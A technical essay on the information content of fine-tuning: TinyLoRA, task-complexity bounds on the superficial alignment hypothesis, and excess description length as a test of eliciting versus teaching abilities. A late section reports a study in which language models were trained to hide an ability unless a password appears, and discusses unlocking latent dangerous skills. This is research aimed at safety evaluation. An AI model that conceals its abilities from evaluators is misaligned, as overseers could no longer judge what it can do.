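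They used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote four solutions to each problem and a program checked the final answers. Training then raised the probability of solutions that scored above the average of the four. In the supervised runs, the model learned to predict the next word of solutions it had not written.

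With 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning scored 91% and supervised fine-tuning scored 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a smaller change

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains both the reasoning that matters and choices of wording and layout that don't. Supervised training doesn't distinguish between them, so the model has to learn to predict both. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each solution was right. With four solutions per problem, that is at most four bits per problem, or 30,000 bits in one pass through GSM8K. If the written solutions average 100 words at one bit per word, they contain about 750,000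 bits. The reward signal is also less noisy, because features unrelated to correctness average out over many samples.

Other work also points to this gap. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. *PreFT* (2026) studied adapters that change how a model processes the prompt but not how it writes the answer. These adapters did worse than ordinary ones in supervised fine-tuning but equally well in reinforcement learning.

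The explanation is less certain. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning with a larger adapter, then used it to train a TinyLoRA student by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every word in them, which provides far more information than a right-or-wrong mark. The student earned, on average, 10% higher rewards on mathematics than a TinyLoRA model trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. It should have done worse if the amount of information were the obstacle.

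Whose text the model learns from may matter more. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both use the model's own solutions, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains it on someone else's. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. The evidence for this alternative is mixed, though. When *PreFT* tried on-policy distillation with its restricted adapters, the score on GSM8K rose very slightly and the score on an instruction-following test fell.

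Distillation also shows how little reinforcement learning may change a model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 100 problems to train LoRA adapters from reinforcement-trained teachers. In all four pairs of models, the adapted model matched its teacher's accuracy on two mathematics tests. Each adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, which is still far more than 13 parameters.

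### How much the 13 numbers add

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives two starting scores for the 7B model on GSM8K, and the size of the improvement depends on which is correct. The text gives 76% before fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters adds 15 points. The main results table gives 88.2%, which would reduce the gain to about three points and would mean that supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters made the model worse. In that table, 76.0% is the score of the smaller 3B model.

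The table shows larger gains on harder problems. Averaged over GSM8K and five other mathematics tests, the 7B model scores 40.3% before fine-tuning, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. But Morris and colleagues took the 40.3% and 55.2% figures from another group's work, so differences in how the two groups ran the tests could explain part of the gain.

The later study *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7% on GSM8K when it always chose its most probable next word. It averaged 51.4% on the same six tests, slightly more than Morris and colleagues reported after training 13 numbers. Training up to four numbers with reinforcement learning changed its accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by at most 1.2 points. The study did not replicate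 the original exactly, because it used different training problems and shared the numbers across layers differently. Still, much of the gain Morris and colleagues reported may have come from the model learning to do under one set of test conditions what it could already do under another.

This model also had little left to learn, because "Instruct" models have already been through post-training. The 26 bytes therefore measure the change from a post-trained model, not from one that was only pretrained, so the small size of the change can't be attributed to pretraining alone. The RoBERTa results don't have this problem.

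Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, without the post-training. They scored it both on answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities and on answers made up of the most probable words. These are the results of reinforcement learning on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, most probable | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, most probable |
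|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 73.3% | 86.9% | 51.0% | 63.9% |
| 16 | 79.7% | 88.7% | 58.3% | 68.6% |

Training four numbers raises the scores of sampled answers by about eight points but doesn't change the scores when the model keeps to its most probable words. Before this training, the model could already solve most of these problems that way, so the change seems mainly to make its sampled answers more like those. Training 16 numbers also raises its MATH-500 score when it keeps to its most probable words, by 4.6 points.

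The result does not carry over well to other model families. On the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, training up to four numbers changed accuracy on the two tests by at most 1.9 points. LoRA, which trains tens of millions of numbers, raised the GSM8K scores of the Llama and Mistral models by about 19 points. So both models had room to improve, but training a handful of numbers in a random subspace was not enough. Morris and colleagues likewise found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

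One possible reason, as Morris and colleagues note, is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. The small change would then still be an effect of compression, in the sense that the unlabelled data X already contained part of the task data Y. But it would be poor evidence about how small a change is enough for a model to learn a kind of problem it has not seen.

### From parameters to bits

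Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the description length of a task for a receiver who already has the pretrained model. The receiver can rebuild the fine-tuned model from just the d numbers and the random seed that generates the map.

This is a reasonable reading, but d is a count of numbers, while description length is measured in bits. At the usual 32 bits each, RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers for MRPC take 6,624 bits. The labels of the 3,700 training examples are all yes or no, so sending them without a model would take only 3,700 bits. At that precision, then, the 207 numbers are not a compressed description of the labels. On QQP, the 774 numbers take about 24,800 bits and the labels 363,000, which is much more favourable, although a complete code would also have to correct the model's errors.

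Fewer bits per number may be enough. The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA take 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. But on the 3B Qwen model, Morris and colleagues found that a few 32-bit numbers worked better than twice as many 16-bit ones, which take up the same space. Zhu and colleagues rounded their trained numbers to a limited set of levels, which made the updates more than 14,000 times as compressible as the teachers' on average. Their models kept between 84% and 97% of the teachers' accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, so very small updates are useful outside mathematics too.

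The number of parameters needed also depends on which changes to the model they can express. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compared several kinds of adapter on logic puzzles, using reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 8B. LoRA at rank 8 solved 11.8% of the test puzzles, and full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. QuanTA, an adapter with a different structure, solved 20.6% while training a small fraction of the model's parameters.

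## Measuring the cost in bits: the shortest program that solves the task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length, in bits, of the complete program that adapts a model to a task. This lets them compare adapters, prompts and sets of training examples on one scale. Counting trained parameters doesn't allow that comparison, since a prompt, for example, changes no parameters. They wanted to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a language model learns almost everything in pretraining and that post-training mostly brings out what it has already learned.

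### Task complexity

A task, in this framework, is a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution over them and a rule for scoring answers. If the task is to solve school math problems, the rule gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the whole distribution. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

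C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T, δ | θ) is the same minimum for programs that can also read θ, the weights of a model, without the weights counting towards the length. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest stand-alone program that solves 90% of a task's problems takes 10 billion bits, and the shortest one that can use the model takes 5,000 bits. The model then holds almost 10 billion bits of information about the task at a score of 90%.

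A program for a task must handle unseen inputs and may make mistakes, unlike a program that reproduces a fixed string, so reading the labels off the order of the examples doesn't help. The shortest program that reaches a higher score is at least as long as the shortest one that reaches a lower score, so the result for each task is a curve of score against length.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

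*LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that post-training (which the paper calls alignment) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training, and the LIMA dataset has only 1,000 prompts and responses.

It is hard to test a claim about "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining those terms. Supporters of the hypothesis have also argued for it in different ways, pointing out that adaptation can take few examples, few parameters or only a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length, claiming that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program with access to a pretrained model can reach a high score. They set no threshold for "short" or "high" because they see no principled way to choose one.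 Under this definition, each of the older arguments describes a way to write a short program.

### Three kinds of program

No algorithm can compute C(T, δ | θ), but the length of any working program is an upper bound. The researchers wrote three kinds of Python programs and counted the bits in each script and in any data or weights it loads.

- **Prompt programs** store a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. The model's own predictions compress this text by arithmetic coding. The program decompresses it and places it before every new question.
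- **Data programs** store training examples. The program decodes a batch with the current model, trains on that batch, and decodes the next batch with the updated model. This is the prequential code with a pretrained starting point, except that it covers the full text of the examples instead of only the labels.
- **Adapter programs** store the trained weights of a LoRA adapter at 16 bits each. In one variant, training also decides how many bits and what rank each part of the adapter gets.

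Prompts mostly give the best scores at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. The researchers also tried storing some training examples plus a few trained numbers that scale the weight changes from each batch, but this combination did no better than the separate methods.

The tests used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without adaptation, they solve between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raises Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. One of about 1.2 million bits raises it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improve on that. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raises Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation.

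### What the lengths include

The Python script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits by itself. Judging by their lengths, the 4,358-bit and 3,992-bit programs are probably prompt programs, which leaves only about 650 and 290 bits for the prompts. That is enough for a few short examples but far too little to teach a model arithmetic or French, so these models must already have had most of the ability. Their low scores without adaptation are probably due in large part to failing to infer what kind of answer the test requires.

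The count leaves out Python's libraries, which contain the code for running the network, training it and decoding compressed text. Treating Python and its libraries as the programming language is reasonable, but the constant in the invariance theorem could easily be larger than 4,358 bits. Comparing the programs' lengths is therefore more informative than the absolute length of the shortest ones.

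Adapters probably need fewer than 16 bits per weight. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and general knowledge can't help compress it. If a trained model encodes it in 500 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 204. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, depending on their rank and which layers they changed. A better code might therefore make adapter programs several times shorter.

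Tan and colleagues also put the same kind of adapter on a network with random weights. When training could also adjust the overall scale of each network's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. So pretraining does not increase the amount of arbitrary information an adapter can store. This fits the compression account, because random tokens share no structure with the pretraining data.

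A fourth kind of program could shorten the curve further. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) improved base models with a short algorithm that needs no training or examples. Ordinary generation picks one word at a time, which can miss the best complete answer. Suppose the first word can be A, which leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, or B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. B is the more likely first word, at 0.6, although the most probable answer starts with A. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives A more weight than B, 0.16 against 0.12.

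The algorithm favours probable complete answers in a similar way. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. On MATH-500 this nearly matched reinforcement learning, and on a programming test it did better. The code would add little to a program's length, but each answer takes much more computation. Task complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time, so this would still count as a short solution.

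Nobody has measured the saving, I(T, δ; θ), because nobody knows the length of the shortest stand-alone program. The saving is at least zero and at most the length of the model plus a constant, since a stand-alone program could include the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, the range is zero to about 112 billion bits. A stand-alone program that solves math problems written in English very likely needs more than a few thousand bits, but showing this would require a kind of lower bound that usually can't be proved.

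### Pretraining and post-training as sources of the saving

Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training comes closest to measuring what pretraining contributes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran their methods on networks with random weights, pretrained networks and post-trained networks. The second test, IFEval, measures how well a model follows rules that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters.

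| Starting point | Best on GSM8K | Length at which GSM8K score levels off | Best on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, random weights | 1.1% | – | 26.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits | 49.6% |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | 82.8% | about 10⁴ bits | 70.5% |

(The random network's 26.6% on IFEval is less impressive than it looks, since even gibberish can obey a rule against commas.)

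Pretraining makes high scores reachable with these methods, but some of the programs that reach them are enormous. SmolLM3's is 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about six gigabytes. That is roughly enough to store 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program is probably just the complete fine-tuned model, and its size is a very loose upper bound on the length of the shortest program. The researchers put the GSM8K training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter.

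After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits bring almost no further improvement. The researchers interpret this as what it means, in information-theoretic terms, to surface pretrained knowledge. But the required program would also become much shorter if post-training had taught the model something entirely new, because whatever post-training adds is stored in the weights, which don't count toward the program's length. A model that learned Finnish from scratch in post-training would then need only a short program to translate into Finnish.

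A short program that brings a pretrained model up to the level of its post-trained version would be better evidence for the hypothesis. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, no program of any length did this. The best score was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% for the post-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also acknowledge that the post-training data included the training material for both tests, so some of the collapse may come from training on that material.

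The definition of pretraining is a further complication. The "pretrained" checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, and the models get considerably more training before post-training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a first stage of 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 3% of them mathematics. Two more stages follow, with 10% and then 13% mathematics, and the last adds instruction and reasoning data. The model then trains on longer texts and on 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning before supervised fine-tuning starts.

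These intermediate stages, often called mid-training, matter a lot for mathematics. According to Hugging Face, the finished SmolLM3 base model solves 67.63% of GSM8K with five examples in the prompt. That is higher than any score the researchers got from the first-stage checkpoint, even by storing billions of weights. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows the 7B model's average on mathematics tests rising from 23.5 after the first stage to 59.8 after mid-training, which added only about 100 billion tokens to the first 5.9 trillion.

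*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) separated the stages in a controlled experiment. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hard out-of-distribution tasks. Much of the sharp drop in program length could therefore come from mid-training. The compression argument would count mid-training text as part of the earlier data X, since a model can learn from it by the same next-word prediction as in pretraining. But this text is much closer to the task than ordinary web pages, so the result is weaker evidence of what general pretraining provides.

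### Compressing the difference in weights

Another way to estimate what fine-tuning adds is to subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and compress the difference. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *BitDelta* that fine-tuning probably adds less information than pretraining because it uses far less computation. Their method keeps only the sign of each weight's change, which takes one bit. It gives all the changes in a weight matrix the same size, which starts as their average size. A short round of training then adjusts these sizes so that the compressed model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's.

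Reducing each weight change from fine-tuning to one bit preserved most of the effect of fine-tuning in the 17 models tested. Llama 2-7B scores 13.57% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and the chat version scores 22.74%. With one-bit changes, the chat version scores 20.24%.

At one bit per weight, BitDelta needs about 3 × 10⁹ bits for SmolLM3, a hundred times the size of the GSM8K training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that such a program is neither short enough nor accurate enough to lie on their curve. BitDelta is useful for storing many fine-tuned models in less space, but it gives only a loose upper bound on how much information fine-tuning adds.

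One-bit compression also works less well after heavy fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. With more examples, the average change in a weight grew more than fourfold, and the changes became harder to compress. One-bit compression cut the GSM8K score of a heavily fine-tuned mathematics model from 88.93% to 39.19%, and the average loss across five models was 56%. The figures for BitDelta are identical to those for plain one-bit rounding, so the comparison may have left out the step in which BitDelta adjusts the sizes of the changes. Adding a low-rank correction, for a total of about two bits per weight, reduced the average loss to 6%.

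### Critics of the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples each of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. In mathematics, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. These results suggest that post-training teaches more than format, because the benefits of learning format alone should run out after a few examples.

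They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. Early support for the hypothesis relied on judgements of this kind, which can evidently favour an answer for its style even when it is wrong.

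Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score for this reason. A task may need very little information to reach 72% and much more to reach 90%, so continued improvement with more data does not contradict the claim that a short program can achieve most of the performance. This reconciles the two sets of results, but without agreed values for "short" and "high", almost any curve is compatible with the hypothesis, and the useful information is in the curves themselves. The LIMA model's failure on GSM8K does not conflict with the 4,358-bit program either, because a few hundred bits about math problems can be more useful for solving them than 1,000 examples of good conversation.

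Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Olmo 3, accepts much of the idea but rejects the word "superficial". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes post-training as elicitation, which draws out and strengthens useful behaviour already in the base model. His essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine and then gains a lot of speed by improving everything around them. He thinks the LIMA paper was right that a few examples can change a model substantially, but wrong to treat the change as mainly one of style. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raise its scores on many other reasoning tests.

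The restated hypothesis avoids this objection because it doesn't mention style. A 650-bit prompt that gets a model to reason step by step counts as a short program even if the resulting behaviour is not at all superficial. Lambert's position is therefore compatible with the restated hypothesis, although the original wording makes them seem incompatible.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used a different definition, calling a change superficial if retraining only the output layer could reproduce it. This layer turns the network's final internal representation into probabilities for the next word. They trained it in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B to imitate the chat versions, leaving everything else fixed. On average, this recovered 58% of the improvement on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.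 It also recovered all of the reduction in toxic and harmful answers.

In one of their examples, the models had to find the total cost of a bakery order. The base model with the new output layer set out the steps correctly and worked out the three amounts, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat version did not make this mistake. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training also improves reasoning and the use of context.

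Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial changes to one layer. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B, the programs were long and the scores low compared with their other methods. The output layer is also larger than it may sound. In Llama 2 7B it has about 130 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, whereas a prompt of a few hundred bits affects the computation in every layer. The missing 42% on GSM8K therefore shows that post-training changes more than the final choice of words, but not how many bits the rest of the change would take.

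## Measuring the cost in labels: drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Two models can score zero on a multiplication test, one because it can't multiply and the other because it can't parse the notation. Fine-tuning may bring both to a perfect score, but it teaches the first a new ability and only draws out, or elicits, one the second already had. One way to tell these cases apart is to count how many bits each model takes from its training labels.

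### Surplus and excess description length

The prequential code, in which Alice sends Bob one label at a time and both retrain as they go, already counts the bits needed to send the labels. But if the labels are noisy, the total keeps growing as more are sent, because even a perfect model needs bits to encode the noise. The number of labels can also change which of two starting points looks better. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input's bits. One learner sees a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other sees the raw bits.

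Suppose there are 100 input bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. With the copy, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode, however much data there is. With the raw bits, each label takes one bit until about 100 examples determine the subset, and later labels take none. The copy therefore gives the shorter code for up to about 210 labels, and the raw bits do beyond that.

To avoid this, Whitney and colleagues choose in advance a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and add up only the loss above it. The result is the surplus description length:

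SDL = Σ max(Lᵢ − ε, 0), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Lᵢ is the expected loss on new examples after training on i labels. If ε is 0.1 bits, the surplus is about 90 bits for the raw input and infinite for the noisy copy, because training on the noisy copy never reaches the target loss.

The sum assumes an endless supply of labels, which fine-tuning rarely has. The natural choice for ε, the best loss any model could achieve, is also usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues replace it with L_test, the loss that the final model actually reaches on held-out examples from the same source. This gives the excess description length:

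EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th label before training on it, so the sum in brackets is the prequential code length. On a graph of loss against labels seen, the code length is the area under the curve, and EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss. Further passes over the same labels add nothing to the first term, because Bob already has them.

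Blier and Ollivier's subtraction, described earlier, is similar but uses the final model's loss on the training labels, which matters when a network memorises. A thousand random labels with four possible values take 2,000 bits to send. Once a network has memorised them, its loss on them is almost zero, so Blier and Ollivier's remainder is about 2,000 bits. But encoding each new random label with that network still takes at least two bits, so its EDL is zero or less.

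### An example with 1,000 labels

In the next example, the 1,000 labels follow a real pattern. One network starts from random weights, and its loss falls evenly from 2 bits, the loss from pure guessing, to 0.4 bits over the whole dataset. The other starts from pretrained weights. Its loss also starts at 2 bits, but it falls evenly to 0.2 bits over the first 50 labels and stays there. We assume each network's test loss equals its loss at the end of the curve.

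| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Bits sent | 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 | 50 × 1.1 + 950 × 0.2 = 245 |
| Residual cost at the final loss | 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 |
| EDL | 800 | 45 |

Before training on the labels, no accuracy test would have told the two networks apart. After training, the pretrained network makes better predictions than the other, having taken in about one eighteenth as much information from the labels.

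A low EDL alone does not mean that the ability was already there. A network that learns nothing also has an EDL of about zero, because its final loss is no better than its first. EDL is therefore informative only alongside the improvement in performance, which here is 1.6 bits per label for the first network and 1.8 for the second.

### How eliciting and teaching differ

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to work out what each process should look like as the dataset grows. In one, the model already has a set of possible rules and only needs to learn which one applies. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If eight rules are equally likely and each gives a different answer, the first label takes three bits to encode and identifies the rule. Later labels take no more bits, so EDL stays at three bits and EDL per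 example falls from the start. Those three bits improve the answer to every later question, so a tiny amount of training can have a large effect.

They also argue that a yes-or-no label can supply many bits about which rule applies, but this is true only when the label is surprising. If just one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" supplies three bits and rules out the other seven, but a "no" is seven times as likely and rules out only one. The average is 0.54 bits, and no yes-or-no label can average more than one bit.

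Teaching looks different when a task has many separate parts. Suppose a model has to learn 100 multiplication facts from examples drawn at random, with repeats. A question costs 5 bits if its fact is new and nothing if the model has seen it before. The formula that Donoway and colleagues derive for this case gives the following:

| Examples | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 bits | 0.44 bits |
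| 50 | 45 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 179 | 267 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 0.50 bits |

After 20 examples, the total includes the bits for nearly 20 facts, but the model still hasn't learned the other 80 or so. New questions therefore take almost as many bits as before, and the subtraction removes most of the total. The amount left per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact, when roughly 83% of the facts have appeared. After that, most examples are repeats, and the total levels off at 100 × 5 = 500 bits.

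EDL per example should therefore fall from the start when training elicits an ability, and rise before it falls when training teaches one. But this difference depends partly on the dataset sizes measured. In the example with 1,000 labels, the pretrained network's EDL per label also rises, from 0.45 bits at 25 labels to 0.9 at 50, before dropping to 0.045 at 1,000. Measurements starting at 50 labels would show only the fall.

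Learning the answer format can also distort the measurement. A model quickly learns to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", and this can account for much of the early improvement. EDL per example may dip once the model has learned the format and rise again as the ability develops, so researchers who stopped measuring during the dip could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

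An ability that helps on only a few questions barely changes the average loss. For example, a rule that saves one bit on 2% of questions lowers the average by only 0.02 bits. Fine-tuning could therefore unlock a narrow but dangerous skill and barely change the EDL on a broad dataset, so anyone looking for such a skill needs a dataset devoted to it.

### Experiments with language models

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Both predicted patterns appeared across the models and tasks. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

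The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which the experimenters taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured EDL on a task that needed it. The pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation, and the information thresholds dropped by a factor of about 10 to 100. So EDL responds to whether a model already has the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show where the knowledge came from, since here the experimenters had just taught it.

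*Bits That Count* reports similar patterns on reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits in a single example drew out a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Donoway and colleagues also found a limit on how much an adapter such as LoRA can absorb before it falls clearly behind full fine-tuning. The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, that is 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and over 10,000 for teaching. Lack of storage is unlikely to explain the limit for elicitation, because Tan and colleagues got adapters to store at least two bits of random data per weight. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open.

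An earlier study from 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, counted trained parameters instead of bits. It trained only a random subset of a model's parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, fitted the relationship across model families, sizes and types of task.

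Closing 95% of the gap is harder than reaching 90% of the final score, which is the target used for intrinsic dimension. But the 50% figure is a best case. A small number of parameters is also only indirect evidence of elicitation, because it does not show how much information from the data went into those parameters.

### Sensitivity to the training run

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model and the task. Suppose a lower learning rate makes the pretrained network in the example take 500 labels instead of 50 to reach the same final loss. Sending the labels now takes 650 bits, and the EDL is 450 instead of 45. The network's prior knowledge is the same, but the lower learning rate has made elicitation look much more like teaching. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same training procedure, though that procedure may suit some models better than others.

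The order of the examples matters less. If they are shuffled randomly, their order does not change the expected code length, although single runs vary. Donoway and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the code length grows with the square root of the number of labels. If the code length of each label typically varies by about one bit, the total for 1,000 labels varies by about 30 bits. That hardly matters for an EDL of 800 bits, but it could obscure one of 45. Any error in the test loss is also multiplied by the number of labels, so an error of 0.02 bits per label shifts the result by another 20 bits.

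EDL can be negative. If the pretrained network keeps training until it overfits and its test loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 bits, its EDL is 245 − 300 = −55 bits. The negative value means that the final model predicts new labels worse than the model did on average during training. It can't be read as an amount of stored information. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is never negative if no training step makes predictions on new data worse on average, which in practice means stopping before the model overfits.

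### What a released model could be made to do

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models many times, sometimes long after release. To compare elicitation techniques under controlled conditions, they trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

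If an ability is latent, someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to unlock it, whereas teaching it would take more data. A low EDL is therefore a warning that the ability may be easy to unlock. A high EDL is weaker evidence that it would be hard, because a better training method might need fewer bits. EDL also leaves out the information in the inputs, although well-chosen questions carry information too. The data programs in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* include the full text of each example, which is closer to what an outsider would have to supply.

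EDL so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a criterion that also applies to reinforcement learning. Training elicits a behaviour if the original model could already produce it within a realistic number of attempts, and creates a capability if it brings new behaviour within reach. Reinforcement learning usually rewards good answers while penalising departures from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

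p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose a model starts out giving a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the right answer with probability 0.001, and the rewards are 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once β drops below about 0.16. Test scores could then jump, even though the model was already giving the right answer about once in a thousand attempts at the start.

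This criterion and a count of bits can disagree. Picking out a one-in-a-thousand answer takes about ten bits and counts as elicitation by either measure. An answer with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ takes only 200 bits to specify, but no feasible amount of sampling would produce it. A written demonstration can supply those 200 bits, while reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts would have nothing to reward. When judging a released model, it therefore matters whether outsiders have good demonstrations or only a way to check answers. Li and Liu's boundary also depends on the sampling method and the budget, so it has no single correct location.

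### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, had already measured the saving from pretraining as an amount of data. They defined "effective data transferred" as the extra task data that a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the pretrained network's loss. On a graph of loss against data, this is the horizontal distance between the two curves, not an area. In the example with 1,000 labels, the pretrained network reaches a loss of 0.4 bits after about 44 labels and the network trained from scratch reaches it after 1,000, so the effective data transferred at that loss is about 956 labels.

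They pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them to predict Python code, and compared them with transformers trained only on Python. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the transferred data came to about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both measured in characters. N is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary and position embeddings. Ten times as much Python fine-tuning data raises D_T by only about half, so the saving from pretraining shrinks relative to the data available. With the same pretraining, a model ten times larger has a D_T about 2.4 times as large.

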